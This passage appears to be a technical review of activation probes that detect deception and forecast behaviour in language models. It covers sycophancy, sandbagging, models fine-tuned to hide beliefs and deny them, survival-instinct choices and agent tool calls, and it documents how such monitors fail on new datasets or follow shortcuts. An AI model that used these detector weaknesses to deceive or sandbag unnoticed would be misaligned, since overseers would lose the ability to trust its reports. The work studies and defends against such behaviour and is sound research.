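The sycophancy result is also weaker than it looks. Every sycophantic reply agrees with the user, but so do 29% of the honest replies in the training data, because the user is sometimes right. A probe that detected only agreement would rank a sycophantic reply above the other 71% and tie with the rest, giving an AUROC of

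0.71 + 0.29 / 2 = 0.855

If the arithmetic set has a similar mix, the probe's 0.879 is barely better than that. Bajwa and Poesio say they didn't check for this shortcut, which they could easily have done by comparing sycophantic agreement with honest agreement.

They also tested whether a direction that classifies well can steer the model when added to its activations. They scaled each direction so that a push of strength 1 moved the average honest activation to the average deceptive one, then asked the model whether the assistant in a transcript had been deceptive. The effect is 0 if the model's answer doesn't change and 1 if it changes by as much as its answers differ between honest and deceptive transcripts. On role-play, a push of strength 2 had an effect of 0.35 along the difference of means and 0.04 along the logistic regression direction, although logistic regression was the better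 classifier. The high-stakes probes showed the same pattern. For sycophancy, the best steering direction came from a probe that had learned which tokens to weight.

Steering changed what the model wrote much less than how it judged transcripts. Another language model rated how deceptive the role-play replies were on a scale from 1 to 10, and steering never moved the average rating by more than 1.3 points. Each average covers only 24 replies.

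### A cross-dataset replication on small models

A small 2026 replication trained probes directly on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test scenarios, using three datasets and five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Honest replies | Deceptive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 84 | 203 |
| Insider trading | 80 | 91 |
| Sandbagging | 512 | 420 |

On unseen examples from its own dataset, a probe's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. When each probe was tested on the other two datasets, the 30 results averaged 0.468, where 0.5 is chance. The lowest scores came from probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging. All five models scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on that transfer, which means their probes tended to rank examples in reverse. The other 25 results averaged about 0.52, so probes typically did little better than chance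 on a new dataset, and the reversal was specific to one pair of datasets.

These results don't contradict the scores on the 70B model, which the replication did not retest. The small models processed replies written by the 70B model, and their probes were trained on the scenarios rather than on honest and dishonest instructions. Some of the samples were also very small. An early split left about 17 honest role-play replies for validation, and scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed before the author switched to cross-validation.

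The difference in format probably explains part of the failure, since the role-play replies are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging replies are answers to multiple-choice questions. Probes trained on sandbagging had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on that dataset for every model, even the one with 1 billion parameters. A model that small is unlikely to represent another model's hidden strategy so clearly, so the probes may be detecting a superficial difference between the honest and deceptive answers.

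The reversal also doesn't always occur with this pair of datasets. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging with one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, and got 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the replication. They used a layer about halfway through the model, while the replication used one just over a quarter of the way through.

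### Personas with false beliefs

von Klinski and colleagues tested directly for shortcuts. They asked three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who would get the answer wrong, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. That gave 8,916 replies. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant normally says, even if the character would believe it.

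In these data, the system prompt reveals the label, because every false reply follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. A second version of the test removes this cue by placing both true and false replies after the persona prompt. The probes are all linear and scored the finished replies in both versions. One of them reads the model's answer to a follow-up question, "Did you lie?"

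In three further tests, truth conflicts with a shortcut that the probe might use. In the likelihood test, a game rewards wrong answers until they become more probable than correct ones. In the belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 times 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves it free to disagree with her. In the compliance test, described earlier, only the wrong answer has the required brackets. An AUROC near 0 means the probe followed the shortcut. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

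| What separates the training examples | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest or dishonest instruction (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Honest or deceptive character (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
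| Similar instructions, another fitting rule | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Reply repeats or contradicts the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

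Most of the earlier probes scored well with the original prompts. When the persona prompt came before both replies, the instruction probe's score fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and the "Did you lie?" probe's fell from 0.90 to 0.33. When von Klinski and colleagues put both replies after the assistant prompt instead, these probes scored 0.82 and 0.99, so the pasted replies did not cause the drop.

Every earlier probe except "Are you being deceptive?" failed the compliance test. The instruction probe also scored below 0.5 on likelihood, so it seems to use both the compliance and likelihood shortcuts. The "Did you lie?" and "helpful AI" probes passed the likelihood and belief tests, so of the three shortcuts, only compliance could explain their failures. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe followed Nora's belief every time.

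But compliance can't be the whole explanation. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt had the worst compliance score, 0.03, but the best result of any earlier probe under the persona prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three shortcut tests but only 0.17 with the persona prompt. Some other cue must be involved there, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge.

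Changing the training data gives better evidence for shortcuts. The paper's own probe is essentially the chat-format probe with added training questions in which the prompt demands the wrong answer, so that truth no longer correlates with obedience or likelihood. This raised the score under the persona prompt from 0.89 to 0.98 on Llama and from 0.22 to 0.99 on Gemma 4.

### Signs of a shared signal

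Probes might also fail because different kinds of deception have nothing in common inside the model. Natarajan and colleagues argue for a moderate version of this view. They wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each. The best single probe, which they chose on validation data, averaged 0.721 over the ten datasets. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

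That second figure overstates transfer, because they used the test labels to make the choice. They checked the idea on artificial datasets where the kind of deception was known in advance. The matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance, so the specialised probes pick up something specific. But many also did well on kinds of deception they weren't trained for, and six of them gave closely correlated scores, which suggests a common component.

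In the same study, the choice of instruction explained 71% of the variation in performance over 2,000 probes, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive. This doesn't follow, because the performance of a probe that only recognised the instruction's wording or mood would also depend heavily on the instruction.

Yoo and Skapars give a stronger reason to think that a transferable signal exists. Their role-play probe scored between 0.61 and 0.87 on three other datasets, but when they restricted it to 8 to 15 well-chosen components of the activations, it scored nearly as well as probes trained on those datasets. They needed labels from the new datasets to choose the components, but the weights came only from role-play. The role-play data must therefore have contained usable information that the ordinary probe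 had mixed with other cues. von Klinski and colleagues' probe, which averaged at least 0.90 for all three models, is further evidence of a transferable signal.

### The same reply under different labels

A probe can also fail a transfer test because the new dataset defines lying differently. Suppose a model playing a conspiracy theorist says that the Moon landing was faked. Von Klinski and colleagues would call this a lie. Someone who judged the statement by the character's beliefs would call it honest, and someone who judged it by intent might call it neither, because the user asked for a performance.

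The effect on the scores can be large. Suppose a probe gives a score of 1 to every case that meets its own definition and 0 to every other case. If a share a of the new dataset's positive cases meet the probe's definition, and a share b of its negative cases don't, then

AUROC = (a + b) / 2

With a and b both at 0.7, a probe that is perfect by its own definition scores only 0.70. If the definitions are opposite, it scores 0. Both results can occur without a shortcut or a poor representation in the model.

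Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that existing datasets mix several things under one label. They are mainly interested in strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may just be reacting to the name. A model told to play a liar may be following instructions without trying to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, so a false reply could be sincere.

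The evidence on whether role-play changes a model's beliefs is mixed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applied truth probes to statements that historical figures believed but that we now know are false. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play these figures changed what it said but had little effect on the probe scores. Fine-tuning it on their answers moved the scores only 5% of the way from the typical score for false statements to the typical score for true ones. Training that made the model broadly harmful moved the scores of false statements about historical atrocities 28% of the way. The role-play results support calling a persona's falsehoods lies, but the statements were in the user's turn, so the probes weren't scoring the model's own replies.

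Longer conversations can have a stronger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a direction on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They included prompts announcing "opposite day" in the training data so that the direction would work even when the model was supposed to answer wrongly. After a conversation in which the model discussed its own consciousness, the direction reversed on questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but it still worked on basic science questions. The reversal could mean that the model changed what it represented as true, or that the direction partly tracks which answer suits the conversation.

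Fiction poses a similar problem for von Klinski and colleagues' labels. On all three models, their probe did worst with a character from a fictional world. One question for the British wizard is whether a winged horse is a living animal. The correct answer in the story is yes, and a model trained on a lot of text about that world may not distinguish the story's facts from real ones.

Sometimes the labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues examined a dataset that labels an answer as a lie if the model gets a dangerous question wrong under a harmful framing after answering it correctly under harmless ones. They used a language model to check the answer key, and its output conflicted with the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. An error in the key doesn't always mean that the model was honest. But if 34% of the cases labelled as lies were indistinguishable from honest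 answers, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.66 + 0.34 / 2 = 0.83.

To get more reliable labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. Some believed that the user was female but claimed not to know. They kept only replies where the chain of thought showed the belief, then trained Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe afresh on each model. Its median balanced accuracy, which gives lies and honest replies equal weight, was 0.52, compared with 0.85 when prompts told the original models to lie about trivia. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly placed threshold accounts for part of the loss. The probe also failed without fine-tuning. When a prompt gave an ordinary model the same secret about the user, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50 and its AUROC 0.68. Since the probe transferred poorly even with better labels, definitions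 can't be the only problem.

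## Recognising behaviour in the text versus predicting what comes next

The lie and deception probes in the previous section all scored finished text. A probe that forecasts behaviour has to work before the model has written it, and perhaps before the choice is fixed. Moving a probe from finished replies to unfinished reasoning therefore puts it in a new situation, even if the prompts, subject and behaviour stay the same.

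Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is +1 if the model will probably comply with a request and −1 if it will probably refuse. The second reflects the text so far, with +3 for compliance, −3 for talk of refusing, and 0 for neither. In finished answers the two numbers always have the same sign, so compliant answers are (1, 3) and refusals are (−1, −3). A difference-of-means probe trained on them has the direction (2, 6) and gives scores of 20 and −20. Halfway through the reasoning, a model that leans towards complying but has written nothing relevant has the activation (1, 0). This scores only 2, so a little noise in the second number could flip the forecast. If the model has just written "I could simply refuse", its activation may be (1, −3), which scores −16 and so strongly predicts a refusal that probably won't happen.

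### Labelling a sentence by resampling

To train a probe on undecided moments, researchers need labels for them. They could copy the final outcome back to every earlier sentence, but reasoning models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same beginning can lead to either outcome. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, estimate a probability for each sentence instead. They cut a response off after the sentence, let the model finish it M times from that point, and compute

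label = (completions that show the behaviour) / M

If the model complies with a request in 7 of 10 completions, the label is 0.7. A linear probe is then trained to output this number from the activation at the end of the sentence.

Producing the labels takes a lot of computation. Kortukov and colleagues started with ten responses to each prompt and describe sampling ten completions per sentence. A response of 50 sentences would need 500 completions, and ten such responses would need 5,000. Only training requires this sampling, as *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* points out about its own resampled labels, and the trained probe needs only the response it is given.

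Ten completions give only a rough label. With 7 successes out of 10, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. If the true probability were 0.7, even a perfect forecast would differ from such labels by 0.11 on average. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that with much more resampling, the estimated probabilities become smooth except at a few forking points, where they change suddenly. Many of the small jumps in the labels between neighbouring sentences are therefore probably noise.

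This affects one of Kortukov and colleagues' examples. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied with a request 70% of the time after an opening sentence that began "Okay, so I need to", and 40% of the time after one that began "Alright, so I need to". They conclude that small differences in wording can have large effects. If both openings had the same true compliance rate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time with ten completions per opening, and about 3% of the time with 30, the number listed for this model in the paper's appendix.

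### Forecasts from the middle of the reasoning

Kortukov and colleagues tested four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B. The first three behaviours in the table come from multiple-choice questions, and the others come from free-form answers.

| Dataset | What the probe forecasts |
|---|---|
| Myopic reward | Choosing a smaller reward now over a larger one later |
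| Wealth seeking | Choosing the option that puts money first |
| Survival instinct | Choosing the option that favours the model's own continued operation |
| Refusal | Complying with a harmful request |
| Prompt injection | Following an extra instruction inserted into the user's message |
| Sycophancy | Siding with a user whom most readers of an online forum judged to be in the wrong |

Depending on the model and behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes across ten responses, so the outcome was often still open when the reasoning began. Kortukov and colleagues treat the remaining prompts as already decided by that point. This somewhat overstates how many were decided, because a model that complies with a prompt 95% of the time will comply in all ten responses about 60% of the time.

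For each behaviour, they trained the probe on 100 examples and tested it on 100 others from the same dataset. A forecast counted as correct if it was on the same side of 0.5 as the label. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 91%, and it was above 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. The forecast probability was typically off by 0.2 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice behaviours and by 0.1 to 0.2 on the others. Some of that error comes from noise in the labels.

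Accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how common each behaviour is. In ordinary use, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option only 7.7% of the time, so a constant forecast of "no" would usually be right. The average errors are better evidence, because the probes clearly beat a constant forecast of the dataset's mean in every combination. Kortukov and colleagues didn't compare the probes with a classifier that reads the same unfinished text. By the middle of the reasoning, the text may already show what the model is likely to choose, so it isn't clear how much the activations add beyond the text.

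Kortukov and colleagues compared the probe with one of the same design trained only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour is already in the text. This second probe was worse at forecasting the outcome from the reasoning for every behaviour. The gap between the probes narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and was roughly zero on the final answers. They say that the second probe relies on detection features, which respond to behaviour already in the text, while the first relies on prediction features, which reflect what the model is likely to do. They conclude that models represent behaviour already in the text differently from behaviour that is likely to follow.

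The practical lesson is sound, but the conclusion about representation is stronger than the evidence. The probe trained on final answers was trained mostly on labels close to 0 or 1, so it will tend to give extreme forecasts, which increases its average error on undecided sentences. Its threshold may also be wrong for unfinished reasoning. An AUROC for each stage would help separate these explanations. The two-number example also shows that a probe trained on finished answers would fail at earlier stages if it gave most of its weight to the text, even if the model represented its leaning in the same way throughout.

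*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* found a similar weakness in four ready-made directions, each built by contrasting sets of examples. The directions were used to predict whether the model would write its marker, just before it began reasoning. Their median AUROCs were only 0.45 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. One reached 0.93 on a single benchmark, but all four were below chance on another.

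Steering gives further evidence that Kortukov and colleagues' forecasts contain useful information. They had each model write ten candidates for its next sentence, and kept the one with the highest or lowest forecast from a small nonlinear probe. On the DeepSeek model, choosing low forecasts reduced myopic choices from 46% to 5%, while choosing high ones raised them to 89%. The effect was much smaller for wealth seeking on gpt-oss-20b, where low forecasts reduced the rate from 7.7% to 6.3% and high ones raised it to 25.3%. This method only needs the probe to rank the candidates correctly, so a poorly placed threshold doesn't affect the result. But they used each probe to steer only the behaviour it was trained to forecast. Neither experiment tests whether a probe trained to forecast refusal, for example, would also work for sycophancy.

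### The next answer mentioned and the final answer

A probe that reads activations during the reasoning may detect the next answer the model will mention rather than its final answer. Activations seem to contain much more information about the next few words than about later ones. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used activations to predict each of the next eight tokens in a chain of thought. For the next two positions, the right token was among the top five guesses more than half the time, and accuracy generally declined after that.

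*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* separates the two signals by reading activations at points where they disagree. Its main test uses synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. For each puzzle the model solves correctly, the paper takes the activations at the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided the model hasn't yet named the right one. It then trains two probes of the same design on these activations, one to predict the candidate the model will mention next and the other to predict its final answer.

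The two forecasts have different chance levels. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had only learned to rule out the right answer would score 1/(K − 1). The study measures the gap between the signals as

gap = [accuracy on next mention − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − average of 1/K]

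| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |

The final answer became easy to read only just before Qwen3.5-4B wrote it. Accuracy was 0.18 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 0.39 at four tokens before, and 0.86 at one. The pattern at the earlier mentions also appeared in layers before the last one, which has to prepare the next token. From layer 20 of 32 onwards, accuracy was above 0.9 for the next mention and at most 0.22 for the final answer.

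Several controls support the result. When the researchers shuffled the labels for the next mention, accuracy was close to chance or below it. The same happened when they took activations from random positions in the same reasoning, so the signal is specific to the moment before a mention. To check whether the final-answer probe was too weak to find a signal, they planted one by adding the correct candidate's own representation to the activations. On Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy rose from 0.221 to 0.975 with the full signal, to 0.317 with a tenth of it, and to 0.249 with a thirtieth. The probe could therefore have found a fairly faint signal of this form. The researchers acknowledge that the model might represent its final answer in another form, which this check doesn't test.

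In an exploratory experiment, the researchers replaced the activation from before the model mentioned one candidate with the activation from before it mentioned another. The model then mentioned the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. Evidently, the next mention can change without changing the final answer. The experiment doesn't show when the model decides, and an earlier attempt to steer the final answer had failed its own check.

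The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions. A probe that combined activations from all of the reasoning so far beat the baseline of always choosing the most common letter by 0.63 when predicting the model's final answer, and by 0.23 when predicting the next option it would mention. The final-answer probe was already 0.40 above the baseline before the model had referred to any option. It was predicting the model's choice rather than the correct answer, since on the 102 questions that the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time.

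As a target, the final answer has the advantage of staying the same throughout a response, while the next mention keeps changing. But the model, task, positions and probe all differ between the two settings, so any of them could explain the reversal. The researchers tried to compare the same models on both tasks, but the next-mention probes didn't train reliably on the puzzles. The main result also covers only small models and correct solutions that mention a wrong candidate first.

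A probe that has learned to predict which option the model will mention next, rather than which it will choose, could easily pass an in-distribution test. It would do well on tasks where the model usually names only its final answer, but fail on tasks where the model works through the options first. Training a second probe to predict the next mention at the same positions would reveal this problem and would take little extra work.

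### When the answer stops changing

Resampling estimates what a model might eventually do, while forcing an answer shows what it would say at a given point in its reasoning. Researchers cut off the reasoning after each sentence, tell the model to stop thinking, and add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They then compare each forced answer with the one the model gives after its full reasoning to see how early it reaches that answer.

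Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, use the model's confidence in its forced answer to label each sentence. If the confidence is p₀ without any reasoning and pₙ with all of it, the threshold is halfway between:

τ = p₀ + (pₙ − p₀) / 2

A sentence is a "no-guess" if confidence is at or below τ. If confidence is above τ, the sentence is a "final-guess" when the forced answer matches the answer after the full reasoning, and a "mid-guess" when it doesn't. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest single rise in confidence. In this invented example, p₀ is 0.1 and pₙ is 0.9, so τ is 0.5.

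| Sentence | Forced answer | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.20 | No-guess |
| 2 | 15 | 0.60 | Mid-guess |
| 3 | 15 | 0.30 | No-guess |
| 4 | 18 | 0.85 | Final-guess |
| 5 | 18 | 0.90 | Final-guess |

The boundary is sentence 4, where confidence rises by 0.55. In real responses, the boundary came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4 26B and after 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset. These figures, from Scalena and colleagues, exclude questions that the model got right without reasoning.

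"Commitment" is a slightly misleading word for what they measure. The boundary marks the point where the model would give its final answer if stopped, but later text can still change that answer. On AIME problems, they randomly changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and forced it to answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they kept only the reasoning up to the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers there, it stayed the same in 61%, so the earlier reasoning matters more. But changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the later reasoning has little or no effect.

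Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, use a simpler definition that ignores confidence. They record the forced answer after every sentence and find the last time it changes. Qwen3-4B's forced answer never changed on 59% of multiple-choice questions, compared with only 19% of problems with numerical answers.

### Transfer between reasoning tasks

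If models reach answers in a similar way whatever the subject, a probe trained on one task should work on others. Four studies provide evidence on this, though their probes predict different things. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) is the largest, covering 25 tasks.

| Study | What the probe forecasts | Tested on unseen tasks? |
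|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning Theater* | Which option the model will finally choose | Yes |
| Scalena and colleagues | Whether the model has a confident answer now, and whether that answer matches its final one | Yes |
| Datta and colleagues | Whether the forced answer has already changed for the last time | No |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Whether an activation would produce the correct answer if copied into a run without reasoning | Yes |

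In *Reasoning Theater*, further training the MMLU probe on 19 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond science questions raised its accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. The probe may already have been using everything the two tasks share, or 19 questions may be too few to improve it.

Scalena and colleagues trained their probe on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and tested it on AIME, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The probe uses the activations from a window of recent reasoning and signals that the answer is final when it predicts "final-guess" for two sentences in a row. The table shows how often it signalled before the boundary and, for the other signals, the median delay after the boundary as a share of the reasoning.

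| Model | Too early, MATH-500 | Too early, new tasks | Delay, MATH-500 | Delay, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 3–20% | 9% | 3–23% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 16% | 0% | 30% | 25–36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0–21% | 19% | 5–47% |

The probe clearly transfers to new tasks to some extent, but less precisely than its reported detection rates of 69 to 99% suggest. The paper defines detection as a signal within two sentences after the boundary. But in nearly all its results, detections, early signals and misses add up to about 100%, so the detection rate seems to include signals that came much later. The Gemma figures for MATH-500 are also uncertain, because the paper gives the share of early signals as 16% in one place and 5% in another.

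Stopping gpt-oss-20b when the probe gave its signal shortened the model's reasoning by 35% on GPQA-Diamond and 25% on AIME, with fairly small losses of accuracy. On the logic puzzles it shortened the reasoning by only 6%, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Scalena and colleagues see the results as evidence of a stable signal inside the model. This is plausible for the mathematics and science questions, but less so for the logic puzzles.

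Datta and colleagues compared linear probes trained on a single dataset with one trained on all their datasets together. They tested the probes on Qwen3-4B at similar savings, with random stopping as a baseline. They describe the pooled probe as nearly as good as the single-dataset probes and suggest that models have a universal signal for when an answer has settled.

| Stopping rule | Multiple choice: tokens saved | Accuracy lost | Numerical: tokens saved | Accuracy lost |
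|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for that dataset | 483 | 1.4 points | 836 | 2.6 points |
| Pooled probe | 533 | 2.0 points | 861 | 7.7 points |
| Random | 513 | 4.5 points | 952 | 21.8 points |

Both probes do much better than random stopping. The pooled probe scores lower on numerical problems, but its accuracy changes in steps of about 1.28 points, which implies a test set of only 78 problems, so the difference between the probes is just four problems.

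The larger problem is that the pooled probe was trained on examples from every dataset in the test. It could have combined a separate signal for each dataset without finding a universal one, as could the truth probes trained on several tasks at once. Leaving each dataset out of training in turn and testing the probe on it would have checked for this.

Mehrafarin and Konstas did test every probe on tasks it had never seen, but their label is less directly about what the model will do next. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each question twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to answer directly. They then copied an activation from the reasoning into the last position of the direct prompt and let the model answer. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" if it was not. On average, 17% of Llama's activations and 28%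 of Qwen's were recovering. They trained linear probes to predict this label from the activation alone.

| Test task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, new questions | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Another task of the same type | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| A task of a different type | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The values are average AUROCs. With 25 tasks, there are 600 ways to train on one and test on another, and for each model 587 of them gave an AUROC above 0.5. This is strong evidence of a shared signal, but many of those AUROCs were only slightly above 0.5.

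An activation's position in the reasoning explains very little of the probes' transfer to other tasks. Earlier activations recover the answer more often, so the probes could have learned position alone. Mehrafarin and Konstas checked this by shuffling the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position and removes any other pattern. Probes trained on the shuffled labels had average AUROCs of only 0.52 and 0.51 on other tasks.

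For Llama, transfer was weakest between arithmetic and the other types of task, with average AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.63. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that arithmetic needs a different kind of computation. But the arithmetic tasks are also the only ones with numerical answers, so the change in answer format could be responsible. The next-mention problem might also affect these labels, because an activation from just before the model writes the correct option could make the direct run write that option immediately. The shuffling doesn't rule this out.

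Even a perfect probe for this label could mispredict the model's answer. On one arithmetic question, Llama's step-by-step reasoning ended with the wrong answer, 80. Yet copying some activations from that reasoning into the direct prompt led to the correct answer, 48. The probe should label those activations "recovering", but anyone who read that label as a prediction that the reasoning would end correctly would be wrong.

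## Forecasting the actions of agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it reads everything that has happened so far, then either replies or uses a tool, such as a search engine, a calculator or a command line. The tool's output becomes part of the next prompt. Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard to undo, so forecasting an action in time to give a warning could be much more useful than forecasting an answer to save computation.

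Forecasts are also harder to test for agents. A single prompt can hold thousands of tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results, and each action changes what the model reads next. The action is also often obvious from the situation. If a user asks about the weather and the model has a weather tool, it will almost certainly use it, so a probe can forecast this just by recognising that the tool fits the request.

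Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests and has a suitable tool for half of them. It calls a tool on 480 of those 500 and on 30 of the other 500. A probe that detects only whether a suitable tool is available would predict 950 actions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.95. But it would be wrong on all 50 requests where the agent did something unexpected, which are the cases a monitor is supposed to catch.

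### Whether the model will call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested their tool-call probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two benchmarks. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that none of the tools can help. The other benchmark combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), simple requests that a tool can handle and requests that match none of the available tools. The label is what the model did after it finished reasoning, so these are true choice probes. Just before the reasoning began, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them.

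Similar results on two benchmarks show that the method can be repeated, but they aren't evidence that a probe trained on one benchmark works on the other. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained separate probes on each benchmark and tested them by cross-validation, fitting a probe to four-fifths of the examples, scoring the rest, and rotating until every example had been scored. They never applied a When2Call probe to BFCL, or the reverse. Both benchmarks evidently have a readable signal, but so do trivia and mathematical word problems, and probes trained on one of those were nearly useless on the other.

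The probe's signal may also come largely from the situation. In one example, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B doesn't call the tool, and the probe gives a call a probability of only 0.16, but the mismatch between request and tool could account for that number. In the BFCL data, calls and refusals to call mostly come from different parts of the leaderboard, so any other difference between those parts would also help the probe separate them. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline, which would have given some idea of how much these cues matter.

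The forecasts got worse soon after the model started reasoning, were least accurate about 5% of the way through, and were nearly perfect by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty. The drop could also be due to the probe's position. The last token of the prompt plays the same role in every example, while the 5% mark falls on an arbitrary word, where the activation may mostly carry information about the next few words. The forecasts at the start and end of the reasoning agreed in over 80% of cases. In the rest, either the early forecast was wrong or the model's choice changed during the reasoning.

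Steering gives better evidence that the early signal is involved in the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues shifted activations in both directions along the difference between the mean activations for calls and non-calls. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction of the shift. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. When they steered Qwen3-4B towards a call on the "Baby Shark" request, the model set the volume to 100.

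### Whether the model needs a tool

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, report similar AUROCs, from 0.89 to 0.96 across six Qwen and Llama models, but for a different label. They had each model attempt every task without tools, and labelled the tasks it failed as needing a tool. Predicting this label is the same as predicting whether the model will answer correctly, as in earlier sections. The label can be very different from what the model chooses to do. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have solved without tools.

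Sun and colleagues make use of the difference between needing a tool and choosing to call one. When the probe indicates that the model doesn't need a tool, they start its reply with a sentence stating this, and the model continues from there. On average this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. They also replaced the probe with the model's own probability of starting a tool call. With Qwen3-4B and about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% using the probe and 85.6% using that probability. So a probe for need is useful here partly because it doesn't predict the model's choice.

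The high AUROCs were measured on the same kinds of task the probes were trained on. The main benchmark has 15 environments, including arithmetic, looking up facts and tracing code, each with three difficulty levels. Each of the 45 combinations supplies 20 training tasks and 50 test tasks. A probe could therefore do well by learning how often the model fails on each combination and identifying which one a test task belongs to. Without tools, Qwen3-14B solved about 78% of easy tasks, 58% of medium ones and 15% of hard ones, so difficulty level alone would predict its failures with an AUROC of about 0.78.

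The probe scored 0.957, much better than that, and it also ranked tasks well within each level. It could still have relied partly on the environment, since naming the capital of France and computing a cryptographic hash both count as easy, but the first is far easier for a language model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out surface cues to difficulty.

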